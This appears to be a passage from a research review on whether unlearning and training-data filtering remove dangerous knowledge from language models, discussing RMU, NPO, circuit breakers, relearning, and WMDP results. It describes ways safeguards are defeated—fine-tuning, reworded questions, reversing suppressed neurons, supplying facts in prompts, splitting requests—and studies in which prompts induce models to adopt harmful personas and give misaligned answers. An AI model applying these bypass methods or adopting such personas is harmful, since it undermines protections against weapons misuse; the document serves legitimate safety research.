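Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turned the worry about leftover knowledge into a definition. Let K be the facts that a model knows, R a set of rules of inference, and Ω(K, R) everything that follows from those facts by those rules. A method that removes the facts U "deeply" unlearns a fact k only if

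k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

which means that k no longer follows from what is left. Suppose a model forgets that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If it still knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Camila's husband, the unlearning was superficial. Wu and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters, using invented families. To remove a single fact, the methods either left too many of the supporting facts in place or destroyed more than 20% of the irrelevant ones.

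In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to do better with larger models. Their method searches for chains of facts from which the model could infer the target, and checks that each chain implies it. It then picks a "minimum cut", the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain it has found. A fact has more weight the more confident the model is of it. The targets were 100 facts about Harry Potter characters. The table gives their results for gradient ascent, in percent. "Chains broken" measures how far the model lost the supporting chains, and "nearby facts" is the share of questions about neighbouring facts that the model answered as before.

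| Model | Facts removed | Chains broken | Nearby facts | MMLU | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 0 | 100 | 81.8 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 79.9 | 88.5 | 81.6 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts | 96.3 | 70.7 | 81.4 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and minimum cut | 92.6 | 74.5 | 81.2 | 88.6 |
| Gemma4-31B | None | 0 | 100 | 76.0 | 81.4 |
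| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 55.2 | 88.8 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all supporting facts | 100 | 0 | 73.8 | 0 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and minimum cut | 69.0 | 90.5 | 75.6 | 69.8 |

These results show the problem with the zebra. Removing all the supporting facts from Qwen barely affected its MMLU score but changed its answers to nearly 30% of the questions about neighbouring facts. Doing the same to Gemma reduced its score on the reasoning test to zero, although its MMLU score fell by only about two points. The minimum cut avoided that collapse but left more of Gemma's chains intact.

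This is also a fairly easy case, because far less other knowledge depends on who is whose cousin in a novel than on elementary chemistry. The minimum cut also became less thorough as the list of targets grew. Averaged over five unlearning methods on Qwen, the score for broken chains fell from 99% with 50 targets to 73% with 200, and a dangerous subject presumably involves far more than 200 facts. The score reflects whether the model still has the supporting facts, not whether it can combine them. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested the reasoning more directly and found that unlearned facts leak through alternative routes, and that questions needing several steps sometimes recovered them more easily than direct ones.

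None of these experiments lets the user add facts. If the user writes a prompt containing the facts P, the condition for deep unlearning becomes

k ∉ Ω((K \ U) ∪ P, R)

for every P that the user might write. No method can satisfy this, because P could be k itself. More practically, a user who tells the model who Wyatt's father is has repaired a broken chain. Deep unlearning raises the amount that the user has to supply, which is worth something if the missing facts are hard to find.

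Premise 4 is therefore plausible for a model with broad knowledge, but it isn't true of every model. de Wynter argues that in-context learning relies on prior knowledge as well as on the examples in the prompt, so a model with no knowledge of chemistry would probably get little out of a pasted chemistry paper. Such a model would also be useless to a chemistry student. The interesting cases are models with partial knowledge, and researchers have studied some of these by training models on filtered data and giving them open-book tests.

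### From a neutral component to a whole model

Premise 1 fits induction heads, which work even on random tokens, better than it fits function-vector heads. One function-vector head can serve many tasks, but its output depends on the task. For example, the vector for giving opposites differs from the vector for translating into German. A later part of the model could in principle respond to one vector and not the other. The ablation studies did not test whether a developer could use this difference to block a dangerous task.

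Even if every head were neutral, premise 2 wouldn't follow. A photocopier's drum reproduces whatever is on the glass, but many colour copiers won't copy a banknote because another part of the machine detects the pattern. Similarly, a model can use the same heads to process a tax form and a virology protocol, then help with the first and refuse the second, if its developer has trained it to do so. ICLGuard, for example, is designed to block in-context learning only for chosen data. Some unlearning researchers have the opposite aim of preserving a model's ability to use removed facts when the prompt supplies them.

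### Three meanings of "inherently dual-use"

People who call in-context learning inherently dual-use could mean any of these claims:

- Neutrality: the component has no subject matter of its own.
- Unavoidability: every useful version of the model has harmful uses.
- Inseparability: no intervention can block the harmful uses and leave the useful ones.

The argument establishes neutrality, at least for induction heads. It makes unavoidability likely for models with broad knowledge, provided that supplied text can help someone cause the harm in question. In a weak sense, unavoidability is true of any tool, since someone can write a ransom note with a word processor. The claim is worth arguing about only for serious harms, where it depends on premises 3 and 4, which hold better for some subjects than others.

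The argument doesn't show that the harmful and harmless uses are inseparable, because it concerns only one kind of intervention, deleting knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues recommend another, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, which is an attempt to separate the uses. They expect filters to be limited too, partly because the same query can be harmless in one context and harmful in another. They also consider teaching the model that some knowledge is off limits, but object that the developer has to foresee the harmful tasks and that an attacker can split a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces. These are reasons to expect some harmful uses to get through, but how many do has to be measured for each intervention.

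### Learning that spreads beyond its subject

Some experiments from 2026 suggest that text about one subject in a prompt can sometimes affect what a model does with other subjects. A block that recognises only one subject, such as virology, works less well when this happens.

In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species, and it began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century. When asked about recent inventions, for instance, it mentioned the electrical telegraph. In February 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues built on this result in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, producing a similar effect with a prompt alone. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, a series of questions with first-person answers containing harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such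 as his birthplace and his taste in music. With about six facts in the prompt, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time.

The model's answers on other subjects changed as well. The researchers asked it five unrelated questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model rate the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. The average fell from about 92 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell less, from about 91 to 74. The average for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell only to between 70 and 80 on the original five. The bird names, which had worked well in fine-tuning, had essentially no effect with up to 90 examples in the prompt. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the examples have to point to a coherent character the model knows well from pretraining.

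In a follow-up with nine characters and thirteen models, Kim, Berczi and Ududec found that 3 to 10 facts were enough to make a model adopt the character half the time. Almost none of the answers were misaligned when the character was harmless, but as many as 80% were when it was harmful. According to *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, models can also infer a character from cues much less obvious than a biography, such as yes-or-no answers to nonsensical questions, and then answer questions about safety as that character would.

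The change seems shallow. When a reader reported that Llama often detected what the prompt was doing, Berczi and colleagues agreed that adopting a character from a prompt is "largely role-play". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examined Llama with truth probes, simple classifiers that read from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. Biographical facts in the prompt made the model respond as a historical figure but changed its internal representation of what is true only a little.

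The effect of in-context examples also depends on the model. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (*Personascope*, June 2026) gave three models examples that pointed to Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort but declined to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly took on the character, which the researchers think is probably due to its safety and character training. Claude surely also has general mechanisms for learning from prompts, so this is some evidence that the harmful use can be separated from the general ability, at least where the harmful use is a change of character.

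These prompts change how a model behaves but don't give it new knowledge, so a biography won't teach a model virology. They are a problem for restrictions that look for a dangerous subject in the prompt. Kim and colleagues found that content filters flagged 3% of the biographical prompts, compared with 24% to 33% of the prompts that directly told the model to play the same character.

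## Does unlearning remove a capability from a trained model?

Unlike a content filter, which checks the prompt, unlearning changes the model itself, so that it can give little help even when a dangerous request gets past the filter. Many unlearning methods now do well on the usual tests of forgetting, but most seem to stop the model from using its knowledge of a subject without deleting that knowledge. A little further training often restores much of it.

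### What the methods train a model to do

Nearly all of them train on a forget set and a retain set at once and minimise the sum introduced earlier,

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

and they differ mainly in the first term.

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. If π(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x, pretraining raises π(x), and gradient ascent lowers it for every text in the forget set by minimising

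L_forget = average of log π(x)

This loss has no minimum, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the text, and the extra changes damage whatever else depends on those weights.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) puts a floor under the loss. Let r be the text's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. The formula that Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) give in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* is equivalent to

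L_forget = average of (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. At the start r equals 1, and NPO changes the weights just as gradient ascent would. After that, its push is 2r^β / (1 + r^β) times as strong. With β = 1, it has dropped to about 2% by the time the text is a hundredth as probable as before, so the model has less reason to fall apart.

Both methods act on the model's output. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, acts on the lists of numbers inside the model:

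1. The developer chooses a layer and draws a random direction u, which stays the same throughout.
2. The model reads a text from the forget set. At the chosen layer, each token t has a list of numbers h(t), and the forget term measures how far this is from c·u, where c is a constant that sets the length of the target.
3. The model reads a text from the retain set. The retain term measures how far h(t) is from h₀(t), the list that a frozen copy of the original model has at the same point.
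4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights in that layer and the two before it to reduce the sum, and then returns to step 2.

In symbols,

L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²
L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Suppose the lists had only two numbers. A token in a virology paper has h = (3, 1), and the target is (6, 8), so the squared distance is 9 + 49 = 58. Training might move h to (5, 7), which reduces the squared distance to 2. If h for a token in a gardening article drifts from (2, 5) to (2, 4.5), that adds 0.25 to the retain term, which is multiplied by α.

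Later layers then receive nearly the same meaningless list for every token of the virology paper and can compute little of use from it. But RMU doesn't change those layers' weights, which may still store the facts. If scrambling the input is enough to meet the training objective, nothing in the objective leads training to delete the facts.

Circuit breaking also scrambles internal activations, and despite its name, it doesn't look for circuits. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, mainly to interrupt a model that has begun to write something harmful. It has no random target. The forget term is

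L_forget = average of max(0, cos(h(t), h₀(t)))

where the cosine is 1 if the new list points in the same direction as the old one and 0 if the two are at right angles. Training thus turns the model's state away from wherever it used to be on harmful text, and a retain term holds it still elsewhere. Zou and colleagues reported little loss on standard capability tests. Xiao and colleagues work with a close relative, MLP Breaking, which does the same to the outputs of MLP layers, where models probably look up many facts.

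### The early results on WMDP

RMU appeared to work very well in 2024. On Zephyr-7B, it cut accuracy from about 64% to 31% on the biology questions and from 44% to 28% on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%. The older methods that Li and colleagues tried removed less of the targeted knowledge and did more damage to general knowledge. The damage from RMU was mostly to neighbouring subjects such as virology.

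These results are for a model that nobody had tried to retrain. A low score alone doesn't show whether a model lacks a fact or has it but no longer uses it.

### Testing whether the information has left the weights

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on the forbidden subject and retesting it also fails to show whether unlearning removed the knowledge. If the score goes back up, the model may have kept the knowledge all along, or the fine-tuning may have taught it again. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that much of the literature has this problem, because tests often add information to the model being tested.

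Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already designed a test that largely avoids the problem. They divided the facts into two groups that reveal as little as possible about each other. One of their datasets contains 20th-century events and their dates, and knowing the year of one event usually doesn't help with the year of another. They had the model unlearn both groups, then retrained it on the first and tested it on the second. If unlearning had removed the second group from the weights, retraining on the first couldn't bring it back.

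After unlearning by gradient ascent, RMU or training on false versions of the facts, retraining recovered at least 88% of the model's original accuracy. Some of that accuracy comes from guessing, which no method can remove. For example, a model that scored 70% on four-option questions before unlearning and 61.6% after retraining would have recovered 88% of its accuracy but 81% of its lead over the 25% expected from guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

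Deeb and Roger also suggest that tests can overstate how well unlearning works if the model learned the facts in a separate round of fine-tuning, because such facts seem easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. A developer worried about a model's knowledge of virology has to remove facts learned in pretraining.

Unlearned knowledge can return even when nobody is trying to restore it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel. Fine-tuning the model on generic descriptions of the characters made it reproduce the passage, even though the descriptions didn't contain it. Researchers call this benign relearning, so a customer who fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose might undo its unlearning by accident.

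When Yoon and colleagues trained on every text for the same number of steps and took the best result during training, text on related topics had only a small advantage over unrelated text in restoring the unlearned knowledge. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about wizards. A benchmark called BLUR had seemed to show that related text works better, but it had used more training steps for the related texts.

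They then made a model forget ten invented authors and tried to restore the authors' names by retraining it. Retraining on questions of the same form about other people restored the names better than retraining on questions of a different form about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored nothing, even with a lot of retraining. It looks as if the model had learned to stop answering a certain kind of question, and a few answered examples of that kind were enough to undo this.

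### High forgetting scores and high recovery

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. This well-documented study came from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft. Microsoft Research publicised the results at the end of November under the title *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*.

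The researchers used TOFU, a benchmark with biographies of 200 fictional authors and 20 questions about each. They fine-tuned the model on all 200, so they knew exactly what it had learned and where it had learned it. Then they had it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

Four of the methods, NPO, RMU, SimNPO and AltPO, change the model's weights. SimNPO is a variant of NPO with a simpler objective, and AltPO is a variant of NPO that also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers. The other two methods, ICUL and SPUL, add to the prompt and leave the weights unchanged.

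The main measure of success was forget quality, which comes from a statistical test of whether the unlearned model behaves differently on the forget set from a model trained only on the other authors. *Co-LMLM* (2026) explains that the score is a p-value and that researchers commonly treat anything above 0.05 as a pass. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO scored far above that threshold, between 0.919 and 0.999 for all three sizes of forget set. RMU scored lower and less consistently, between 0.466 and 0.765. The prompt-based methods' scores fell almost to zero when the model had to forget 20 authors.

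Gupta and colleagues then had another language model reword, in eight styles, the 40 questions about two authors the model had been trained to forget. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as recovery.

| Method | Forget quality | Recovery | Retained ability (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% | – |
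| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 0.497 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 0.484 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 0.495 |
| ICUL | 0.405 | not tested | 0.445 |
| SPUL | 0.266 | not tested | 0.228 |

So the best method lowered recovery by less than 15 points. SimNPO had nearly perfect forget quality, but in three quarters of the tests the model still revealed some of the information it was meant to forget. The last column combines scores on the remaining fictional authors, real authors and general facts. It compares the methods with one another but not with the model before unlearning, so it doesn't show how much other knowledge the model lost.

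The recovery rates are probably too high in absolute terms. A threshold of 0.2 is lenient, and when a person checked ten of the replies, the automatic verdict was right for seven. Two of the three mistakes were plausible wrong answers that counted as leaks. Some correct answers may also be guesses. Gupta and colleagues highlight a question about where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and a model that was never trained on anything about this person might well answer Kuwait. The recovery rate of a model that was never trained on the two authors would show how much of the 72.8% is guesswork, which comparing the unlearned models with the original does not show.

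Still, guesswork seems unlikely to explain the whole result. The gap between the two measures is understandable, because forget quality compares the probabilities a model gives to right and wrong answers under ordinary questions. It doesn't measure whether the model will state the answer when someone asks differently. With only 40 questions, the test can also miss moderate differences.

Recovery depended a lot on the question format and was lowest for multiple-choice questions, at 45% to 70%. This is a concern because the field relies on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) warns that multiple-choice tests can fail to show what an unlearned model writes when it answers freely.

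Plain translations of the 40 questions into seven languages recovered very little, 2.95% as measured by word overlap with the correct answer, and nothing in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. This is encouraging only if the measure works across languages, since a correct answer in Hindi would share few words with an English reference.

### How a model can keep what it appears to have forgotten

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) examines the internals of publicly available models that other researchers had made to unlearn the cybersecurity part of WMDP. It concludes that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. A Chinese news report on this work at Anthropic, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), says that changing a few dozen of 460,000 neurons brought the hacking knowledge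 back.

Some of the 23 models scored close to 25%, the score expected from random guessing, when they had to choose one of the letters A, B, C and D. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

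They found that this happens in two ways. Some methods install something like a switch. When the model reads text about cybersecurity, the switch turns on and disrupts its calculations, much as you would expect from RMU's objective. The methods with the lowest test scores tended to work this way.

Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and a tamper-resistance method called TAR act near the model's output. The model seems to compute the right answer partway through its layers, and the last layers then suppress it. Certain neurons (individual units in the MLP layers) that were active on all text before unlearning became 3 to 50 times as active afterward, and hundreds of times as active with TAR.

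The experiments support this explanation because reversing the change brought answers back, which could not have happened if the facts had been deleted. In a few models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Two other unlearning methods had shifted the model's internal state in one overall direction, and cancelling that shift raised the share of questions where the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

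*Suppression is not Deletion* reports similar evidence for a different kind of knowledge. It tested four unlearning recipes on models that write code, where a developer may want to remove outdated ways of using a software library. After unlearning, simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations could still distinguish outdated usage from current usage.

Xiao and colleagues propose a mathematical explanation for why the changes are so easy to reverse. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set vary most. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation and represent what many texts have in common. The many minor directions represent more of what is specific to one text.

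Unlearning mostly moves the model along the dominant directions, presumably because that is the quickest way to change its behaviour on the whole forget set at once. But retraining on any similar text pushes along the same directions, and so it undoes the change. In their simplified model of training, the share of the change along direction k that T steps of retraining reverse is roughly

R_k ≈ 1 − exp(−a · σ_k² · T)

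where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and a is a constant. Suppose there has been enough retraining to reverse 95% of the change along a dominant direction, so that a·σ_k²·T is 3. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is 0.03 and only 3% of the change is gone. The approximation treats training as linear, which it isn't, but their measurements show the same pattern. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change along the dominant directions and much less along the others.

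### Attempts at durable removal

If this account is right, unlearning should last longer when it works through the minor directions. Xiao and colleagues' method, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before computing the forget term, so that training can't rely on those directions. They combined MCU with several existing objectives and with CIR, an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang that removes dominant directions from the weight updates.

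The table gives their results in percent. They used Deeb and Roger's test, retraining the model on 80% of the facts and then asking it about the other 20%.

| Subject and method | MMLU | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
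| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Biology, original model | 65.1 | 64.0 | – |
| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

This is a large improvement on the methods of 2024. After RMU, relearning restored about 90% of the lost accuracy on cybersecurity. After all three techniques were used together, relearning restored 18% on cybersecurity and about 9% on biology. The combination lowered the MMLU score by less than one point.

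CIR accounts for most of the improvement, though. It lowered the cybersecurity score after relearning from 55.8% to 37.2%, and adding MCU lowered it by another 5.6 points. Without CIR, adding MCU to RMU lowered the score only from 54.6% to 53.9%. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the scores before and after relearning, which MCU narrowed from 17.0 points to 5.7. About half of that narrowing comes from a higher score before relearning. Models treated with CIR alone score 20.2% before relearning, which is below chance and suggests that they still have some information about the right answers and avoid them.

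A control experiment supports their explanation. When they removed 32 random directions, or 32 with middling variance, instead of the dominant ones, accuracy after relearning was about 37%, no better than with CIR alone. Removing the dominant directions also helped in models from Google and Alibaba. But the main experiments measure only how well the models withstand relearning. Xiao and colleagues leave testing with cleverly worded prompts to future work, and Gupta and colleagues recovered most of their fictional authors with such prompts alone.

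Yoon and colleagues propose a simpler remedy for accidental recovery. Before unlearning, they paraphrase the forget set so that the same facts appear in many sentence forms, which prevents the model from meeting the unlearning objective by refusing just one form. Paraphrasing suppressed benign relearning, sped up forgetting and reduced the loss of other abilities.

A more radical approach is to discard the old weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested how well unlearning could work in the best case. They took a model with the unwanted ability and trained it to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted data, which made its behaviour about as good as an unlearned model's can be. A little fine-tuning still brought the ability back. A model can therefore behave as if it lacks an ability that it still has, and better training objectives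 for the same weights may not be enough to remove it.

Their solution was distillation, in which a new model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. An unlearned teacher doesn't display the unwanted ability, even though part of it remains hidden in the model, so a student that starts from random weights has little to learn it from.

Training a student from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a compromise that they call UNDO. It partly overwrites the unlearned model with random noise,

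θ_student = (1 − a) · θ_unlearned + a · noise

and then repairs the result by distillation from the undamaged unlearned model. With a = 0 nothing has changed, and with a = 1 the student is entirely new. More noise destroys more of the hidden ability, but it also destroys more of what the developer wants to keep, and then the repair takes longer.

At UNDO's strongest setting, the treated model was as resistant to relearning as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. UNDO used 60% to 80% as much compute as training from scratch and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. These figures come from small models and artificial tasks, such as removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP, a harder test.

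More than half the cost of a new model is a lot to spend on a procedure that originally appealed because it avoids retraining. Companies that already distil their large models into smaller ones would find it more attractive, since they could unlearn first and get the extra durability at little additional cost.

### Damage to other abilities

RMU lowered MMLU scores by only about one point in Li and colleagues' tests, but in Xiao and colleagues' comparison it lowered them by 12 points when used to unlearn cybersecurity and almost 20 when used to unlearn biology. The two groups used different models and training texts, so neither result can be generalized to every use of RMU. A developer would have to measure the loss again for each model and forget set.

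Small losses on MMLU can also conceal larger ones elsewhere. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and Fleming (2025) searched for questions that standard benchmarks leave out. In the worst case, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7% of the test cases, although the original model could answer them. This figure is the maximum from a deliberate search for gaps, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

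The neurons that Shone and Dunlap describe suggest how such holes might arise. In one Llama model, the same neuron is active for questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it contributes the word "John". Deleting it to remove knowledge of password cracking would also make the model slightly worse at answering questions about the New Testament.

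A single fact also depends on many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts tested, the researchers had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model lose the fact. When they intervened on the neurons behind the authorship of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. This is roughly what one would expect if the fact had really been removed, because the model still gave a famous Latin American writer, but the wrong one. The result is quite different from that of the 14 unlearned models that still ranked the right answers first.

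Unlearning can also harm a model by leaving it unable to use a removed fact even when a legitimate user supplies it in the prompt. MMLU wouldn't detect this either.

### What a developer can promise

In the NeurIPS 2025 version of *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper and colleagues trace much of the confusion to the use of "unlearning" for two goals, removing information from a model's parameters and keeping the model from producing certain outputs. A developer can achieve either without the other. The models that Shone and Dunlap examined often did not give an answer that was still in their weights, and a model that was never trained on a fact may be able to infer it from what else it learned.

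They argue that unlearning isn't a general-purpose way to limit what a generative model does, though they don't reject it altogether. Anyone can check a developer's claim that a model performs near chance on a particular set of questions. But that result is far from enough to show that the model cannot help with a biological weapon, which would also have to hold for rewordings nobody tried, after later fine-tuning, and when a user adds information.

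Even the weaker claim that unlearning removed the knowledge from the weights is hard to verify. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, no standard evaluation reliably distinguishes suppression from real forgetting, and no standard benchmark tests a model against an attacker who has the weights and knows which unlearning method the developer used.

Suppression is more useful to a company that keeps its weights private and doesn't let customers fine-tune, because its users can only try to recover the suppressed knowledge through prompts. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that prompts may be enough for a persistent user, at least with a small model and facts as simple as an author's birthplace.

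## Does filtering the training data keep a capability out?

Data filtering removes a subject from the training data before training begins, whereas unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the subject. If the filter missed nothing, the result would be the model that exact unlearning is meant to produce, one never trained on the material.

Filtering keeps specialised knowledge out of small models with little damage to their other abilities, and some filtered models have withstood far more fine-tuning without regaining that knowledge than models that had it removed by unlearning. But filtered models can still use the missing knowledge when a prompt supplies it. For protein models, where the relevant training data is public, restoring the lost ability cost less than $100.

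### How a document filter works

O'Brien and colleagues built a filter against the knowledge that the biology part of WMDP tests. It works like this:

1. A language model reads about 15,000 papers on sensitive topics and lists technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. A term stays on the blocklist only if sensitive papers account for at least 40% of its occurrences in a collection of biology papers. That leaves 6,178 terms.
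2. A program searches every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the training data, which settles the matter for more than 90% of documents.
3. A classifier, in this case a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to be sensitive. The filter removes a document if any part of it scores above a threshold.
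4. The developer trains a new model from scratch on what remains.

The classifier checks documents flagged by the blocklist, since many of them are harmless. On a set of labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the sensitive ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were sensitive. One of its terms is "bioinformatics", and a leaflet that tells people to cover their coughs might contain two blocked terms and be flagged. The classifier also errs toward removing harmless documents, because the researchers set its threshold at about 1%. It therefore removes a document with an estimated 2% chance of being sensitive. The whole procedure added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

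### What filtering kept out of a language model

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first stage used 500 billion tokens of web text, and the second used 50 billion tokens that included more scientific papers and worked instructions. Their "strong" filter used only the blocklist and removed 8.42% of the documents from the first stage and 9.36% from the second. The "weak" filter did the same in the first stage but added the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96%.

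The researchers also had to fix the test, because a model can get 46% of WMDP's biology questions right without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest answer. They dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. In a second version of the test, they hid the options and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the text of each answer, as Shone and Dunlap later did.

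| Training data | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |

The filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when the answer options were hidden, but kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown. Some of that lead may come from general tricks for multiple-choice tests, which the repair can't have completely excluded.

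General ability hardly changed. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, about 9% of the model's margin over guessing, and the weak filter hardly lowered it. On one of the four general tests, which involves predicting the last word of a passage, the score rose seven points with the weak filter. Removing biology is unlikely to explain that rise, so differences of a point or two may have other causes too. All these models are weak by current standards, and a stronger model could lose more.

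The filter's blocklist came from WMDP's own collection of papers, which includes the papers behind the test questions. A developer filtering against a real threat can't count on that advantage and would have to guess which papers to block.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a more modest result from Anthropic. The team tried six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models with and without the flagged documents. The best filter lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of an already small margin above chance. Scores on general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose showed no significant drop at the chosen threshold.

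Their experiment also shows how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate detector on their test documents, but it was too expensive to run on all the training data. When they used it as a second step after a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that their machine-written test documents were too different from real web pages. They did not test whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

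### Fine-tuning a filtered model

A model trained on filtered data has seen hardly any material on the subject, so its score can improve only as fast as it learns that material from scratch.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens from WMDP's own papers. The longest comparable attack they found in earlier work used 3,000 steps. They report that the filtered models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below those of the unfiltered model. A model protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles its activations when the subject comes up, returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

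One attack that directly alters a model's internal activations worked surprisingly well on the filtered models, but it raised scores only when the answer options were visible.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering by teaching models false biology in the second stage of training. This did not clearly help, and the false documents often raised the models' test scores. They suspect that any text that resembles biology helps a model exploit weaknesses in the test.

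### When the prompt supplies the missing passage

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a filtered model can learn the filtered-out material from its prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn 1,000 abstracts from WMDP's papers into 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question was meant to be answerable by an unaided expert, hard for a non-expert, and trivial for anyone who reads the abstract. The model gets only the question in the closed-book version of the test, and gets the abstract as well in the open-book version.

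The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book exam. With the abstract in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. So filtering removed the knowledge but left the ability to learn from a prompt almost intact. Shumailov and colleagues had predicted this for models that never see the forbidden material. The unfiltered model may have done slightly better because it could combine the abstract with what it already knew.

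After the researchers added circuit breaking, the filtered models no longer answered correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. But every defence they tested failed when they both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstract.

| Attack | Filtering alone | Filtering and circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract in the prompt | fails | holds |
| Fine-tuning, question alone | holds for 10,000 steps | holds for 10,000 steps |
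| Fine-tuning and abstract in the prompt | fails | fails |

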